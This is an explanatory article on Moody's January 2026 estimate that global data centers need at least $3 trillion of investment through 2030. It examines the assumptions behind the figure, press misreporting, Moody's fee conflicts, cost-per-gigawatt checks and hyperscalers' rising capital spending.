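# Moody's estimate that data centers need at least $3 trillion of investment by 2030

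## What did Moody's publish in January 2026?

On 12 January 2026 Moody's Ratings, one of the three largest credit rating agencies, forecast that data centers worldwide will need at least $3 trillion of investment from 2026 through 2030. A data center is a building that holds large numbers of computers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Banks, governments and websites have relied on data centers for decades, but in the past few years artificial intelligence (AI) has become the main reason to build more of them, because training and running AI models takes a great deal of computing.

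Moody's published the forecast in *Data Centers – Global: 2026 Outlook*, a short report for lenders and investors. Its subtitle is "Capacity growth remains robust as tenants prioritize speed to market". The first analyst on its contact list is John Medina, a senior vice president in global project and infrastructure finance, who also spoke at Moody's webinar *2026 Data Centers Outlook*.

### Builders, tenants and lenders

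The biggest users of data centers are hyperscalers. These companies run very large cloud data centers for their own products and to rent computing to other firms. Moody's counts six in the United States: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave. CoreWeave is far smaller than the other five and mainly rents out GPUs, the specialized chips that do most AI computing.

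A hyperscaler can build a data center itself or rent one from a developer. A developer typically signs a tenant before construction starts, then borrows against the promised rent. Because this borrowing depends on leases, the report discusses them at length.

A company's capital expenditure, or capex, is the money it spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The company can pay for these out of income or borrow in the credit markets, which are the markets for bank loans, bonds, private loans from investment funds and insurers, and securities backed by assets.

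A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, and of how much lenders would lose if it did not. Moody's scale runs from Aaa, the lowest risk, through Aa, A, Baa, Ba, B, Caa and Ca to C. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 subdivide most of these grades, with 1 the best. Debt rated Baa3 or higher is "investment grade", meaning it has a low to moderate risk of default, and many insurers and pension funds hold little else. Moody's also attaches an outlook (positive, stable or negative) to show which way a rating is more likely to move. The six companies had the following ratings in the January report.

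| Company | Rating | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Aaa | Stable |
| Alphabet | Aa2 | Stable |
| Meta | Aa3 | Stable |
| Amazon | A1 | Positive |
| Oracle | Baa2 | Negative |
| CoreWeave | Ba3 | Stable |

Moody's rated Microsoft one step above the US government, which it had at Aa1. Oracle was one step above the bottom of investment grade, with a negative outlook, and CoreWeave was three steps below that bottom step. So a lease with a hyperscaler can be backed by one of the safest borrowers in the world or by a company whose debt many institutions would not buy.

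### The five findings

Moody's expected data center capacity to keep growing at a double-digit rate. It measured growth using projections from the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that tracks data centers by the electricity they consume. The agency's figures were 436 terawatt-hours in 2024, an estimated 525 in 2025 and about 600 in 2026, 14% more than in 2025. One gigawatt of power running all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of energy, so 600 terawatt-hours is an average draw of roughly 68 gigawatts (this conversion is not Moody's). Projects of more than 300 megawatts, or 0.3 gigawatts, were due to start opening in 2026.

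Hyperscalers have leased most of the new space in advance, so Moody's inferred that the risk of a glut of empty buildings is limited, except in China, where it thought developers might be building too much. These leases also leave owners and lenders dependent on very few tenants. Moody's said the building race was still in its early stages and expected growth to continue for the next 12 to 18 months, a much shorter period than the five years covered by the $3 trillion forecast.

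The second finding is that construction is held back mainly by electricity and regulation. Getting a grid connection often takes longer than building the data center, and some new sites run on their own temporary power while they wait. In some markets, residents oppose new projects because of their demand for power and water and their effect on household bills. Other places try to attract developers, as Brazil does with ReData, a special tax regime for data centers.

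To get data centers built faster, tenants have begun to accept construction risks that they used to leave to others. Some now agree that a building can count as complete before power and other essential utilities are available, and some share the risk of unexpected events. Moody's considered this change good for financing the projects because it helps offset the risk that a rushed building will be finished late. Tenants have mostly accepted late buildings instead of enforcing the often heavy penalties in their leases. Moody's thought this could change once supply catches up with demand, which it did not expect for several years in most markets.

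Tenants are also paying more. In northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, rents for hyperscale space rose from $110–150 per kilowatt per month in 2024 to $130–190 in 2025, the trade publication Construction Dive reported. At the 2025 rates, a hypothetical 100-megawatt building would rent for $13 million to $19 million a month, though that calculation is not from Moody's. Moody's attributed the increase to strong demand and the higher cost of new facilities amid shortages of skilled labor, raw materials and equipment.

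Fourth, credit markets are adapting to the size of the projects. Most development money so far has come from project finance (lending repaid from one project's income), bank loans to companies, private capital, and equity from developers or tenants. Long-term investors have grown more willing to lend during construction, but they generally don't want to rely on a tenant renewing its lease. Developers have responded with loans that the rent can pay off within the first lease, and first leases increasingly run beyond 15 years. A creditworthy tenant remains essential. AI start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic may be the main users of a new building, but Moody's expected a large technology company to back the lease, directly or indirectly.

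GPUs are the largest single expense in building an AI data center, and Moody's understood that tenants usually replace their servers every four years for the most advanced work, such as training large language models. Over the life of a building, the computing equipment can therefore cost several times as much as the building itself. Moody's expected owners and users of GPUs to look for lenders beyond the traditional banks. Capacity's *Data centre investments could reach $3tn in five years* (2026) quotes the report as saying that owners who can show that their chips stay useful for longer "may be able to extend and widen their financing options".

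### Where the money comes from, according to Moody's

Moody's based the $3 trillion on capital spending by six large technology companies. They spent about $400 billion in 2025, and Moody's saw them on track to spend $500 billion in 2026 and $600 billion in 2027. Moody's has since raised its forecasts to $800 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027, the Thai news site RYT9 reported on 1 December 2026. The $3 trillion is a worldwide total that covers computing equipment, the buildings with their mechanical and electrical systems, and new power plants.

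Moody's said banks will continue to play a "prominent role" in financing new data centers under construction, with institutional investors lending more and more alongside them because the sums are so large. It did not say what share each group would provide. The phrase "prominent role" does not describe the whole $3 trillion, a large part of which goes to computing equipment.

Moody's didn't say what percentage of the total companies will borrow, and the share can't be calculated from its other figures. It reported that US issuers sold about $15 billion of asset-backed securities in 2025, which are bonds repaid from a pool of income such as data center rents. They also sold about $11 billion of commercial mortgage-backed securities tied to a single property or borrower, up from $3 billion the year before. Together these equal less than 1% of $3 trillion, and much of this debt replaces earlier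 construction loans rather than adding to total investment. The capex figures don't show the share either, because they record what a company bought and not how it paid. Microsoft, for example, may have used cash from its customers or the proceeds of a bond.

Press coverage made the borrowing sound more definite. Bloomberg News' *Data centers will need $3 trillion through 2030, Moody's says* (2026) opened by saying that the capital "will rely on the might of multiple areas of the credit markets". On its own, that suggests lenders will provide the $3 trillion. Two sentences later, the story says "much of that capital" will come directly from big technology companies, which is a fair reading of the report. The Independent, in *AI's insatiable thirst for data centers will need $3 trillion in investment*, went further, saying that much of the money "will have to come from creditors", but later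 said that most of it will come from big technology companies. Both statements could be true if those companies borrow heavily, but Moody's made no such estimate in January.

Some outlets also misreported the dates. Moody's chart has five annual bars, from 2026 to 2030. The Independent gave the period as four years, perhaps by subtracting 2026 from 2030. Construction Owners' *Moody's: Data Center Spending to Hit $3T by 2031* (2026) seems to have added five to 2026. Construction Dive also got the timeline wrong at first, then corrected it to 2030. FinAi News ran the Bloomberg story with a subheading that placed the six companies' $500 billion in 2025, although Moody's forecast that sum for 2026. Several outlets, including Bloomberg and Capacity, described the $500 billion as data center investment. Moody's presented it as the companies' capital expenditure, a wider category that for Amazon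 also includes delivery warehouses.

Moody's blog post *Data centers: Managing risk amid a market boom* gave an earlier figure, advertising a podcast with the claim that AI-driven investment in data centers "could top $2 trillion in the next four years". The post has no date, but the five research reports it promotes all came out between 5 and 13 May 2025, so the figure very probably dates from that spring. Spread evenly, $2 trillion over four years is $500 billion a year and $3 trillion over five is $600 billion, a rise of a fifth in well under a year. Moody's did not make this comparison, and it is rough because the periods differ and "could top" is a weaker claim than "at least".

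Moody's changed its emphasis along with its figure. In May 2025 it led with the risks of overbuilding and outdated technology, and warned that the point at which growth levels off had become harder to identify. By January 2026 it led with strong demand and advance leases. Medina kept some of the earlier caution, telling Bloomberg in remarks that Insurance Journal carried that the capacity "will be needed at some point in the next 10 years or so" and that the pace of adoption is hard to predict. On that timeline, a loan due in five years could mature before the capacity is needed.

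### Who pays Moody's

Moody's has a financial interest in the borrowing it writes about. Most companies that issue debt pay the agency to rate it, as Moody's discloses at the end of its publications, so more debt means more fees. The arrangement also gives an agency a reason to be lenient, since a borrower who dislikes its view can often hire another agency. Critics made this point forcefully after the 2008 financial crisis, when large numbers of mortgage securities with top ratings failed.

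AI has been good for Moody's ratings business. In prepared remarks for the company's February 2026 earnings call, chief executive Rob Fauber said the agency had rated a record $6.6 trillion of debt in 2025. In the fourth quarter, it rated more than $70 billion for companies including Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, partly in connection with their AI programs. Ratings revenue rose 17% that quarter from a year earlier, and Moody's listed very large bond sales by hyperscalers among the causes.

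Ratings revenue was growing faster by the summer, rising 25% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Earnings Whispers' *Moody's Corporation Q2 F2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). On that call, Fauber described AI as becoming "one of the largest capital formation stories in the global economy". By then, hyperscalers had issued more debt than Moody's had forecast for all of 2026, and more than they had issued in the previous three years combined. Moody's rated deals including a financing of roughly $4 billion for Beacon Point, a 350-megawatt campus by the developer Hut 8.

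These figures measure the volume of debt, not the agency's income from it. About 20% of the second quarter's issues above $5 billion had a link to AI, and Fauber said that issuance had grown at a double-digit rate even without AI data centers and hyperscalers. As the investment site TIKR pointed out, Moody's also earns lower fees, relative to the amount raised, from large and frequent investment-grade borrowers such as the hyperscalers than from complex structured deals. AI debt is a substantial and growing source of income for Moody's, but the agency does not depend on it.

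Rating agencies answer the charge of bias with internal rules, disclosure and regulation, though borrowers still pay for their own ratings. Moody's has policies on the independence of its ratings and rating process. Each year it publishes information on links between its directors and the companies it rates, and on rated companies that own more than 5% of its shares. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission regulates Moody's and bars the people who decide a rating from negotiating the fee for it. Agencies also argue that a rating nobody trusts is worthless to the borrower who pays for it, and Moody's lists a loss of credibility among the risks to its business.

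Moody's conflict of interest probably doesn't justify discounting the $3 trillion estimate by much. The outlook is general research that doesn't determine any borrower's rating. If Moody's had inflated the number to win business, one would expect spending to fall short of its predictions, but so far the companies have spent more. The conflict bears more directly on the ratings themselves. An agency can forecast the volume of borrowing well and still rate the borrowers too generously, an error that shows up only when the loans fall due.

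## What does the $3 trillion count, and does it add up?

Moody's breaks down the $3 trillion in a single chart, which divides each year's spending into computing equipment, buildings and new power capacity. The bars are not labeled with amounts and the text does not give the split, so readers can only estimate how much of the total is for chips.

The building category includes the mechanical and electrical systems that cool the computers, reduce the grid's high voltage to a level they can use, and keep them running through a power cut, as well as the structure itself. Utilities and independent power producers often own the plants in the power category, so technology companies and data center developers will not spend all of the $3 trillion themselves.

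### What Moody's assumed

The forecast applies American costs to the whole world. Moody's acknowledged that this may make the total too high, because it attributed half of the growth in demand to the Asia-Pacific region, where construction is cheaper. The error is probably small. Cheaper labor and land bring down the price of a building, but chip makers sell the same GPUs in many countries, and computing equipment is the largest cost. If buildings made up a quarter of the spending, and half of them cost a third less than in the United States, the total would fall by about 4%. (Those proportions are an illustration and not Moody's.)

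Moody's assumed that new combined-cycle gas turbines would meet half of the additional power demand. A combined-cycle plant burns gas to drive one turbine, then uses the waste heat to make steam for another. Moody's didn't say what would supply the other half, or whether it would cost anything. Existing plants with spare capacity, for example, would need little new investment.

A 50% share for gas fits the United States better than the world. In *Energy supply for AI*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose demand figures Moody's used, projects that renewables will meet nearly half of the additional demand worldwide over five years, followed by gas and coal. For the United States, the IEA projected that gas plants would generate over 130 terawatt-hours more a year for data centers by 2030, according to an extract in REGlobal. That is a little over half of the roughly 240 terawatt-hours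 of growth it expected in American data centers' consumption.

The total would be higher if Moody's had included the high-voltage lines that carry electricity over long distances. Moody's may also have underestimated the number of power plants, because data centers that generate their own electricity usually build more capacity than they need, to cover breakdowns and maintenance. Moody's noted this but didn't say whether its forecast allows for it. In 2026 the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* put the excess at 30% to 70% for sites that rely on their own gas plants.

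Moody's left out most of what a reader would need to reproduce the forecast. The report has no cost per gigawatt, no number of gigawatts and no estimate of how heavily the new data centers will run. Moody's also doesn't say whether the amounts allow for inflation or include land, or whether the computing category includes replacement chips. Moody's described a four-year cycle for the most advanced work, so a server installed in 2026 could need replacing in 2030, within the forecast period.

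It's also unclear how Moody's combined its two starting points. In the text, Moody's bases the forecast on capital spending by the six hyperscalers, but the chart's title describes it as the investment needed to keep up with projected growth in capacity. The six companies are expected to spend $1.1 trillion in 2026 and 2027, which leaves $1.9 trillion for 2028 through 2030. That is about $633 billion a year, only slightly more than the $600 billion Moody's expected from those companies in 2027. Not all of their spending is on data centers, but Chinese technology companies, independent developers and utilities will be spending too. On Moody's inputs, $3 trillion leaves room for very little growth in annual spending after 2027, which may be why Moody's says "at least".

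### The electricity forecast

Growth in capacity, which Moody's measured using the IEA's figures for electricity use, is a separate way to test the total. The Portuguese translation of the report seems to put consumption in 2026 (about 600 terawatt-hours) 20% above the 2024 level (436 terawatt-hours), but the difference is 38%. English trade coverage from January 2026 correctly gives 20% as the increase from 2024 to 2025.

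Moody's described the 2024 figure as actual consumption, but the IEA can only estimate it, because few operators report their electricity use. The IEA's estimates also differ between publications. *Energy demand from AI*, published in April 2025, estimated about 415 terawatt-hours for 2024 and projected 945 for 2030, growth of around 15% a year. The IEA's 2026 update put 2025 consumption at 485 terawatt-hours, up 17% from 2024, and projected 950 for 2030. Moody's figure for 2025 was 525 terawatt-hours, about 8% higher than the IEA's. Moody's credited its numbers to the IEA without naming a publication, so the reason for the gap isn't clear.

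The gap has little effect on an investment forecast, which depends on how much consumption grows rather than where it starts. Moody's gave no number for 2030 in its text, but the scale of its demand chart runs to 1,000 terawatt-hours. If that is the 2030 level, consumption grows by 475 terawatt-hours from 2025. The IEA's update gives 465, and PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in 'new era' for energy, says IEA* cites over 460 from another IEA report.

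### What a gigawatt costs

Converting electricity capacity into dollars requires a cost per gigawatt. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, estimated it at about $41 billion in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026). He started from a representative 200-megawatt campus for training AI models.

| Part of the campus | Cost for 200 megawatts | Cost per gigawatt | Share |
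|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $5.6 billion | $28 billion | 68% |
| Building, with mechanical and electrical systems | $2.2 billion | $11 billion | 27% |
| Power connections | $0.4 billion | $2 billion | 5% |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $41 billion | 100% |

If the same proportions held for the whole $3 trillion, computing equipment would cost about $2 trillion and buildings about $800 billion. Moody's gave no such breakdown. The split matters to lenders because a building can earn rent for decades, while a GPU loses its value much sooner.

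In a September 2026 draft, Van Nieuwerburgh bases the computing estimate on the site's power supply. Cooling and other overheads use about 33 of the 200 megawatts entering the site, leaving 167 for the computers. A rack, a cabinet holding 72 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, draws roughly 142 kilowatts, so the site can run about 1,170 racks. At around $4 million each, they cost $4.7 billion in total, most of the computing budget.

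Van Nieuwerburgh calculated the same $5.6 billion differently in the March draft, assuming that GPU-based training took up 70% of the campus's capacity and that the equipment cost $40 million per megawatt. The match shows that the result doesn't depend on a single assumption, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the same author chose the inputs for both calculations. In slides for a lecture that month, Van Nieuwerburgh divided the computing budget further: 70% for GPU servers, 15% for networking, 7% for storage, 5% for racks and assembly, and 3% for ordinary processors. GPU servers would then cost about $3.9 billion, nearly half the price of the campus.

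The $0.4 billion for power pays for substations, transmission upgrades and the connection to the grid, but not for power plants. Moody's, by contrast, counted the plants and left out transmission.

Other estimates per gigawatt vary widely, partly because some count only the power that reaches the servers, while others count everything the site draws. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, made up of $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for the rest. Its estimate per gigawatt of total power is closer to $30 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion is also per gigawatt of total power, so it is more than a third higher than Epoch's equivalent figure.

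The chips are also getting more expensive. In late 2025 the brokerage Bernstein estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity cost about $35 billion with a recent generation of Nvidia's systems, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an article on Investing.com. Nvidia's own figure was $50–60 billion, which Bernstein thought was a forecast for later generations. The first evidence on the next generation, Vera Rubin, comes from Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles AI servers. Its chairman expected a one-gigawatt site to cost up to $47 billion, according to Hassan Mujtaba, in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The site would hold 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, or about $32 billion in total, which leaves about $15 billion for everything else.

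Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has given a still higher figure of $60–80 billion per gigawatt, in The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality*. Huang knows what his company's future chips will cost, but he also benefits when customers expect to spend more on them.

### Working out the total

These figures allow a rough check of the $3 trillion. The calculation is not Moody's, and Moody's may have worked quite differently.

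1. Consumption grows from 525 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 1,000 in 2030, an increase of 475.
2. At 8.76 terawatt-hours a year per gigawatt, the increase equals an average load of 54 gigawatts (475 ÷ 8.76).
3. Data centers don't draw their full power all the time. If they average 70% of it, a load of 54 gigawatts requires 77 gigawatts of capacity (54 ÷ 0.7).
4. At $41 billion per gigawatt, 77 gigawatts cost about $3.2 trillion.

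The 70% is close to the 71%, an average of four estimates, that Epoch AI used in a cost model of a large AI data center. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated a similar amount of construction in a scenario with constrained demand, with 78 gigawatts of AI-related capacity costing $3.7 trillion over five years, or about $47 billion per gigawatt.

So $3 trillion is a reasonable price for the expected growth in capacity. The match is less certain than it looks, though, because modest changes in the use rate or the cost change the total considerably. The table gives the total in trillions of dollars, with the same growth in electricity use throughout.

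| Average use of capacity | $30 billion per gigawatt | $35 billion | $41 billion | $47 billion | $60 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.1 |

Some evidence supports the 50% row. *Increase in global electricity demand by sector, 2024-2030*, an extract that appears to come from an IEA report, puts worldwide data center capacity at 97 gigawatts in 2024 and 225 in 2030. Together with the IEA's consumption figures for those years, these numbers imply that data centers use only 48% or 49% of their capacity on average. At 48%, meeting the growth in demand would require 113 gigawatts of new capacity and cost $4.6 trillion.

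That is probably too much. The IEA counts nameplate capacity, the most power the installed equipment could draw, according to a note to *Data centre capacity as a share of peak demand by selected country*. Operators fill new data centers gradually and often get a bigger grid connection than they need at first. A hall without servers lowers the average use rate, but its owner hasn't yet paid for the servers, which are two-thirds of the cost.

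The check also assumes that every new data center costs as much per gigawatt as an AI campus. In its 2025 projection, the IEA attributed almost half of the growth in data centers' electricity consumption to accelerated servers, which use GPUs or similar chips, and about a fifth to conventional servers. Most of the rest was for cooling and other equipment that both kinds need, so conventional servers would make up around two-sevenths of the new computing. If they cost half as much per gigawatt as AI servers, which is only a guess, the total falls from $3.2 trillion to $2.9 trillion.

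Treating power the way Moody's did makes less difference. Removing grid connections and transmission upgrades from Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate lowers it by about $155 billion. Adding gas plants to supply half of the 77 gigawatts would raise it by about $115 billion, at a hypothetical $3 billion per gigawatt.

Replacement chips could add much more. A company that swaps old servers for new ones may spend billions without using any more electricity, so a calculation based on growth in consumption leaves out that spending. On Moody's figures, consumption rises by 164 terawatt-hours between 2024 and 2026, which requires about 27 gigawatts of capacity running at 70% use. Replacing all the computing equipment in that capacity after four years, at $28 billion per gigawatt, would cost around $750 billion by the end of 2030. The figure could be lower, because many servers do less demanding work and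 last longer. It could also be higher, because the new chips may cost more and companies will also replace equipment from before 2025.

If Moody's included replacements on that scale, about $2.25 trillion would remain for growth. Spread over 77 gigawatts, that is $29 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch's estimate for total power. If Moody's left replacements out, the full $3 trillion comes to $39 billion per gigawatt, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate. Both figures are plausible, so the total doesn't show whether Moody's counted replacements.

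The check may also come out low because of timing. A data center takes two or three years to build, so companies will spend money in 2029 and 2030 on sites that open after 2030. They had also paid part of the cost of the sites opening in 2026 before the forecast period began. While construction is accelerating, the spending on sites that open after 2030 will be larger than that earlier spending.

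The result depends on demand growing as the IEA expects. If consumption started from the agency's lower figure of 485 terawatt-hours for 2025 and still reached 1,000 by 2030, the same method would give $3.4 trillion. In the "Headwinds" case of its 2025 report, the IEA assumed that companies adopted AI more slowly and that shortages delayed construction, and consumption leveled off at around 700 terawatt-hours after 2030. Growth from 525 to 700 would require only about $1.2 trillion. Moody's figure of "at least" $3 trillion is therefore the investment needed if demand follows the agency's central projection, and slower growth could require less.

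Since then, spending has also risen much faster than expected electricity use. In its 2026 update, the IEA expected capital spending by the largest technology companies to rise another 75% that year, but it raised its projection for data centers' electricity use in 2030 by only 5 terawatt-hours. It said supply chain shortages made faster growth less likely in the near term. More expensive chips, replacements and early payments for later projects could help explain the difference.

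### The figures for Asia-Pacific

Moody's regional numbers are harder to reconcile with its total. Moody's gave Asia-Pacific half of the growth in demand but estimated that the region would need up to $900 billion, at most 30% of the $3 trillion. Half of the growth is about 39 gigawatts in the check above, so investment would be about $23 billion per gigawatt in Asia-Pacific and $54 billion in the rest of the world. Cheaper construction can't explain a gap that wide, because most of the money goes on computing equipment.

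"Half" may be a little high for Asia-Pacific. In the IEA's 2025 projection, worldwide consumption grows by 530 terawatt-hours from 2024 to 2030. The United States accounts for about 240, China for 175, Europe for more than 45 and Japan for 15, which leaves no more than 55 for all other countries. China and Japan together have 36% of the growth, and Asia-Pacific would reach only 46% even if it had all of the remainder.

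A bigger problem is that Moody's seems to have measured the region's capacity more narrowly than the IEA does. It counted about 16 gigawatts in hyperscale, colocation and "edge" data centers. (Colocation centers rent space to several tenants, and edge centers are small sites close to users. The Portuguese phrase for "edge" literally means "cutting-edge", which is probably a mistranslation.) Moody's said these made up 60% to 65% of the region's capacity, and the rest was in centers that companies run for themselves. That implies a regional total of 25 to 27 gigawatts. But in the extract with the worldwide capacity figures, China's capacity grows by around 180% to almost 70 gigawatts in 2030, so China alone must have had about 25 gigawatts in 2024. If the $900 billion covers only part of the region's data centers, it will look small beside a global total that covers all of them.

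Moody's expected the 16 gigawatts to double in five years and described this as growth of about 20% a year, but doubling in five years takes only 15% a year. At 20%, capacity would multiply by 2.5 and reach 40 gigawatts. The translator may have dropped "more than" before "double", since Moody's also lists a July 2025 infographic with the English title "Asia-Pacific data center capacity will more than double by 2030 on AI surge".

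The cost estimate is also more consistent with 20%. If the region added 16 gigawatts for $900 billion, each gigawatt would cost $56 billion. That is far above Van Nieuwerburgh's American figure, even though Moody's considers the region cheaper to build in. If the region added 24 gigawatts instead, each would cost $38 billion. Even with that correction, the $900 billion is a poor guide to Asia's share of the $3 trillion, because Moody's appears to have calculated the two separately.

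## Has $3 trillion turned out too low?

The world will very probably spend much more than $3 trillion on data centers by 2030, which is consistent with Moody's estimate of "at least" that much. Moody's started from the capital spending of six companies, and their spending has far exceeded its expectations. In January it forecast $500 billion for 2026 and $600 billion for 2027. By the end of November it had raised those forecasts to $800 billion and more than $1 trillion, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026).

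If the new forecasts are right, the six companies will spend at least $1.8 trillion by the end of 2027. That is 60% of Moody's worldwide total in the first two of its five years (this comparison and the calculations below are not Moody's unless noted). It leaves $1.2 trillion for 2028 through 2030, or $400 billion a year, which is about what the six alone spent in 2025. The $3 trillion also has to cover investment by Chinese technology companies and independent developers, as well as new power plants.

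Some of the six companies' capex isn't for data centers, so the comparison is a little unfair to Moody's estimate. If a fifth of it went to other things, they would spend $1.44 trillion on data centers by the end of 2027. For the total to stay within $3 trillion, everyone else's spending and the six companies' spending after 2027 could add up to no more than $1.56 trillion.

### Why "at least" still holds

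Moody's estimate is a minimum, so higher spending can't prove it wrong. The total would have to end up below $3 trillion, which would now take a collapse in spending. Bank of America expects worldwide data center spending to reach $1 trillion in 2026, the Russian trade site ServerNews reported in *Мировые затраты на строительство ЦОД уже в этом году достигнут $1 трлн* (2026). If that spending rises by a quarter in 2027, as Moody's expects for the six companies, and then halves every year to about $160 billion in 2030, the five-year total would still be more than $3.3 trillion.

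Moody's chart shows the investment needed to keep up with demand. Companies can spend more than that by building too much or by paying early for sites that open after 2030, so spending above the estimate doesn't by itself show that Moody's underestimated the need. But if equipment has become more expensive, the same capacity requires more money, and the original estimate of the need was also too low.

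Moody's was still using the old total in the summer. In *Sustainable debt finds a niche in data centers*, dated 9 July, Swami Venkataraman (2026), who heads Moody's assessments of sustainable finance, wrote that the world would need at least $3 trillion of data center investment "over the next five years". In another report that month, Moody's forecast that the six companies would spend about $785 billion in 2026 and close to $1 trillion in 2027, according to an article on the trading platform Webull. Moody's had therefore made nearly all of its upward revision by July, adding only $15 billion to the 2026 figure between then and November.

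Venkataraman's article is about green bonds and mentions the $3 trillion as background in its first sentence. He probably carried the number over from January, so the article is weak evidence that Moody's recalculated with the higher spending and got the same answer.

### What the companies plan to spend

The January forecast was out of date within a month. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta said late that month it would spend $115–135 billion in 2026, and that Alphabet announced a larger budget on 4 February. *Alphabet shares drop amid increasing AI fears*, an article on Investing.com, put Alphabet's range at $175–185 billion. At the midpoints, those two companies would spend $305 billion of the $500 billion that Moody's expected from all six. The remaining $195 billion was less than Amazon and Microsoft together had been on course to spend in 2025. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*, a review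 of that year by the education company DeepLearning.AI, put Amazon's infrastructure budget at $125 billion and Microsoft's spending on data centers at $80 billion.

Moody's was not unusually cautious. Alphabet's first spending plan for 2026 was about 50% above the $119.5 billion that Wall Street analysts had expected. Outside forecasts soon caught up. By late February, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, estimated capital expenditure on data centers at roughly $646 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

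Three companies' plans for 2026 now add up to more than Moody's January forecast for six.

| Company | 2025 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | about $91 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Amazon | about $125 billion (expected) | about $200 billion |
| Meta | about $72 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total, at midpoints | about $288 billion | about $540 billion |

Meta's range comes from its October results, as reported in EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Amazon's figure is older and predates its second-quarter results in the summer. Subtracting the $540 billion from Moody's $800 billion leaves about $260 billion for Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave together, or less if Amazon has since raised its plan. Microsoft's and Oracle's forecasts are hard to add to the table because their financial years end in June and May, so each forecast covers parts of two calendar years.

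Alphabet's capex rose from $35.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $44.9 billion in the second and $51.4 billion in the third, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Each figure was at least double that of the same quarter in 2025. To meet its plan for the year, Alphabet has to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter. Meta's third-quarter capex nearly doubled from a year earlier, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

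This pattern makes the forecast for 2027 easier to believe. If Alphabet spends $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter and keeps up that pace, it will spend about $250–290 billion in 2027, which is 29% to 42% more than in 2026. For Moody's forecast to hold, the six companies' combined spending has to grow by 25% or a little more. Alphabet could still miss its fourth-quarter target, since it would have to spend at least 23% more than in the third quarter.

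Capex is an imperfect measure of investment in data centers, and the size of the error varies by company. The error is small for Alphabet, because about 60% of its planned spending is for servers and 40% is for data centers and networking equipment, according to a July research note from S&P Global (2026). Amazon's capex includes delivery warehouses. Meta's guidance includes principal payments on finance leases, which work much like loans to buy the asset, so some of the spending in its guidance pays for equipment or buildings that Meta already uses.

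These figures exclude other data center spending, such as what developers pay to construct the buildings they lease to hyperscalers. Alphabet also sells complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs. Its inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and Rijo noted that Alphabet's results included no explanation for the increase. If the inventory consists of chips for sale, they will count as capex only for the customers who buy them.

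### Why spending exceeded the forecast

Companies are spending more because they expect more demand for AI. The extra money can buy more capacity, the same capacity at a higher price, or equipment that a company would otherwise have bought later.

Alphabet says it is short of capacity. In February its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that he expected to "go through the year in a supply constrained way", despite the large increase in spending. A company has reason to tell shareholders that customers are waiting for what it builds, but Alphabet has since raised its budget, first to $180–190 billion and then, in July, to $195–205 billion.

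Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said the primary cause of the July increase was "an acceleration in the delivery of capacity to meet growing demand", according to an article carried by Webull. Faster delivery alone moves spending to an earlier year without adding to the five-year total. But Ashkenazi also expected capex to increase significantly in 2027, so Alphabet was not simply bringing forward next year's spending.

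Most of the surprise came from Alphabet's and Meta's first plans for 2026, not later increases. Analysts expected Alphabet to spend $119.5 billion, and the midpoint of its plan is now $200 billion. Three-quarters of that difference was already in the February announcement. Meta has raised its midpoint from $125 billion to $140 billion since January. Early delivery and price increases during the year can explain only the smaller, later revisions, although the companies may have allowed for higher prices in their first plans.

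Prices have probably risen, but estimates of the increase depend heavily on which figures are compared. Foxconn's figure of $47 billion per gigawatt for Nvidia's next generation of chips is a third higher than Bernstein's $35 billion for a recent generation. If Moody's had assumed the lower cost in January and companies were now paying the higher one, the 60% increase in its forecast for 2026 would reflect 34% higher prices and only 19% more capacity.

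Another pair of estimates points to a much smaller increase in cost per gigawatt. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. In October 2026, Bank of America estimated $49 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity, which is probably a similar measure. That 11% rise would leave room for 44% more capacity. All of the increase is in computing equipment, which costs about $38 billion per gigawatt in the bank's estimate and $30 billion in Epoch's. The rest of the data center costs less in the bank's estimate, which suggests that some of the difference comes from how each group sorted the costs.

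Both comparisons are imprecise because they use figures that different organizations calculated with their own methods. A higher price per gigawatt also isn't necessarily inflation, since new chips usually do more computing with the same electricity. A company that pays a third more for a gigawatt may get more than a third more computing from it.

Capex has risen sharply while the IEA's forecast for electricity use has barely changed, which also suggests that price and timing matter a good deal. If technology companies were adding and running far more capacity than the IEA had assumed, its forecast should have risen too, unless the agency was too cautious.

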